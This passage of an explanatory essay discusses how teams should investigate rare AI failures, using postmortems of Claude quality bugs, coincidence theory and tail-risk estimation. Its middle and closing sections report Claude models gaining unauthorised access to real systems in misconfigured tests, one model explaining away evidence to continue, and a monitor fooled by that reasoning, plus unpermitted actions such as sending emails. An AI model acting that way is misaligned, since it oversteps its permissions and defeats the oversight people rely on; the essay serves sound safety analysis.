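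| What the team might mean | What it needs to show |
|---|---|
| We found no cause | What it checked, and how likely each check was to reveal a cause |
| No further factor matters | That the rate of leaks stayed the same when it varied the likely factors, over enough runs to notice a change |
| The cause isn't worth finding | How often leaks will happen, how much harm they do and what a longer search would cost |

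A team can truthfully say it found no cause even if it hardly looked. Its failure to find one supports the claim that no further factor matters only if the search would probably have found such a factor had there been one, which is Mayo's principle again. The judgement that a cause isn't worth finding depends on the effort required, and it can be right even when a cause certainly exists.

### Complaints that looked like normal variation

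In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the first reports were hard to tell from "normal variation in user feedback". The company opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run the models.

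One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. After a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers, this rose to 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people got a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Another bug occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer. The last bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and it sometimes made the most probable token disappear. Whether this happened depended on which other operations were running and whether debugging tools were on.

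Anthropic says the result "looked like random, inconsistent degradation". Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. In mid-August the company could truthfully have said it had found no cause, but that would have been very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

Several overlapping causes are easy to mistake for chance. An engineer looking for a single change that explained all the complaints would not have found one, because the bugs started on different dates, affected different models and had different symptoms.

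Finding one cause doesn't always rule out others either. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced this to two parts of the software that rounded numbers differently, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault, which then began to affect users.

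Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from the following spring. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, complained that it had become less intelligent, but at first neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problem. There were again three causes: a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers caught it by removing lines from the model's instructions and running a wider range of tests to see what each line did. One of those tests showed a 3% drop. By then some users felt "gaslit", Fortune (2026) reported, so a company that treats complaints as noise can lose its users' trust as well as time.

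We shouldn't conclude from these two cases that most waves of complaints have a hidden cause. Companies write postmortems when they find a cause, not when complaints die down by themselves.

### A search that found no root cause

In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because the tests were misconfigured. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept explaining away evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Researchers looked for the origin of this habit in the model's training but did not find a definitive root cause.

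Their report is still useful because they describe what they checked. They ran 12 test scenarios on models going back to the Claude 4 series and found the least bias in the reasoning of the newest ones. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for several models, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so training probably wasn't rewarding them directly. They also took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and gave it more exercises in respecting limits. Its biased reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

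The exercises are therefore a difference-maker. They help explain why Mythos 5 was worse than it could have been, but not why a language model reasons like this at all. (Aspirin relieves headaches, but people don't get headaches from a lack of aspirin.)

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises of this kind and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs, so it could not tell from the tests whether the difference was real. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

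The assessment also describes a good outcome that was probably luck. Another model in the incidents stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, which looks like evidence of good values. But when the researchers reran the model many times from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the runs. People seldom investigate why something went well, so this kind of luck is easy to miss.

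Anthropic's search for further incidents shows why the quality of a search matters. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others as serious. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper on testing models with past conversations, distinguishes two requirements for such a search, enough data and a method sensitive enough to recognise misbehaviour in it. The second search had far more data, and it found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that its method was sensitive enough.

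Developers sometimes report odd behaviour without saying whether they looked for a cause, so readers can't conclude that nobody found one. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, makes this complaint about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model. According to the critique, the card lists risky actions the model took without permission, such as sending emails, but includes no investigation of why.

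### Testing for coincidence

When OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025, it didn't find the numbers especially alarming. It looked again after GPT-5.4 mentioned them even more. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly, not concentrated in one personality.

The same reasoning applies whenever someone calls a set of odd events a coincidence. Bhogal, in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, says a coincidence involves a striking match between separate events and a certain lack of connection between them. Drawing ball number 11 from each of three urns may be a coincidence, but not if somebody heated those balls so that you could find them by touch.

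On the traditional view, the events in a coincidence are unconnected, meaning that neither caused the other and they share no cause except remote ones like the Big Bang. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, gives the example of a theatre company in which the leading man falls ill whenever the leading woman does. This is not a coincidence, because they eat together and had shared tainted food. So a claim that something was a coincidence can be false, and we can test it by looking for a common cause, such as a shared meal.

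Suppose our email agent leaks a file in 10 of 10,000 runs. Six of those 10 runs used the calendar, although only 5% of all runs do. If the calendar had nothing to do with the leaks, the probability that six or more of the 10 would use it is about 3 in a million. Even if the team checked 100 equally common features before noticing this one, the probability of finding such a cluster in any of them is at most about 3 in 10,000. The team should now switch off the calendar in a new set of runs, because the calendar may only tend to be in use when the real cause is present.

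The leaks could be evenly spread and still have a common cause. If the agent's standing instructions were at fault, every run would contain the cause, so the leaks wouldn't cluster. To detect a cause like that, the team has to change something all the runs share.

The traditional view also needs correcting, because the parts of a coincidence can have a common cause, as Lando (2017) argues in *Coincidence and Common Cause*. In her example, a boy throws a ball that hits the high A on a piano on one balcony, then bounces and hits the high A on a piano on another. His throw caused both notes, yet it seems to be a coincidence that they were the same. De Rizzo doubts this example because hitting the first note helped to send the ball to the second. In his better example, flipping a switch makes a machine draw a numbered ball from the first of 100 urns and then draw another from the urn with that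 number. It draws a 4 from the first urn and then a 4 from the fourth. The flip caused both draws, but it doesn't explain why the numbers match.

We therefore need to find what caused the match, not just what caused the events. If someone tells an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes two files that belong to the same customer, the instruction caused both deletions but may have nothing to do with the customer. The team can repeat the task with other files and see whether the agent keeps deleting that customer's files.

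Someone can also explain every event in a pattern and still miss the reason for the pattern. Bhogal discusses the eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot, who found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. In principle, someone could trace the physical causes of every birth, but the 82 years would still look like a gigantic coincidence. The philosopher Philip Kitcher prefers an evolutionary explanation: more boys die in infancy, and evolution tends to even out the numbers at the age of sexual maturity. Similarly, someone could trace each of ChatGPT's goblins to a particular random draw without discovering the reward signal.

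### One bad action in 1,000 runs

Often there is only one event, so there is no pattern to examine. If our agent leaks one file in 1,000 test runs, the best estimate of the rate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from about 25 to 5,600 leaks in a million runs. Even 1,000 runs with no leaks would be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 leaks in a million.

It is just as hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the team rewrites the agent's instructions and then sees no leaks in 1,000 runs. If the true leak rate were still 0.1%, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no leaks. The team would need about 3,000 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

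If an agent leaks a file in 0.1% of runs, every run may carry the same small risk, or one input in 1,000 may cause a leak every time. To find out, the team can run the input that led to the leak another 100 times. If the agent leaks the file in most of those runs, the cause is probably in the input. If it never does, the input isn't a reliable trigger, though it may still have raised the risk.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues similarly tested 313 harmful requests on five fairly small models trained to refuse them. At temperature 0, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. At temperature 1, with 10,000 answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the answers, and with so many answers, even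 rare mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Nobody can afford 10,000 answers to every request, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They steer the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, collect k answers, and correct for the steering:

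estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

Here p(x) is the probability that the ordinary model would write answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the steered model would. Suppose 100 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each was 2,000 times more likely under steering, so p(x)/q(x) is 1/2,000. The ordinary model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would probably have included no harmful ones. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss kinds of harmful answers that the steered model rarely writes.

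They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates for rare behaviours varied widely between models and between sets of prompts. A rate measured for one model on one set of prompts may therefore not hold for other models or prompts.

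Developers also try to forecast what will happen after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of many prompts is to produce a bad response, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. From this, the researchers could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

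OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a new model writes its own replies to past conversations. Predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some were off by much more. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. People may also use the new model differently from the old one.

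Such estimates tell a developer how careful to be. They don't tell anyone why the agent leaked the file.

### What a longer search is worth

A rough rate can be enough to decide whether to keep looking. If each leak costs $1 to fix, leaks in a million runs will cost at most about $5,600, and months of an engineer's time would be hard to justify. If each leak costs $10,000, even the lowest estimate is $250,000. The width of the interval matters only when the cost per leak is between these two figures.

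On this basis, OpenAI was right not to worry much about goblins in November 2025, since an occasional mention of one does little harm. But the cause of a behaviour can matter more than the behaviour itself. OpenAI eventually learned that a habit it had rewarded in one personality could spread to the rest of the model, and the next habit to spread this way might be more harmful.

Sometimes a developer can remove a problem without confirming its cause. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Claude Sonnet 4, but they undid the suspect change for that model. This was sensible because undoing it had little downside and they had already confirmed the fault in another model.

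Other safeguards are harder to rely on when the cause is unknown. If an agent does something harmful in one run in 1,000, and a monitoring program misses 1% of harmful actions, we can expect undetected harm in only one run in 100,000 if the two failures are independent. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. The model's bad reasoning had caused both the harmful actions and the monitor's failure to flag them. A team that doesn't know why its agent misbehaves can't safely assume that its monitor's failures are independent of the agent's.

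Clustering is a good reason to keep looking, because it suggests that there is a cause and where to find it. A changing environment is another. The routing bug became up to 20 times as common after a routine change that nobody connected with it at first, so a team that had measured the bug in mid-August and decided to tolerate it would soon have faced a much bigger problem. If a team does stop, it should record what it checked, the rate it measured and the conditions at the time, so that someone can tell later whether the decision still makes sense.
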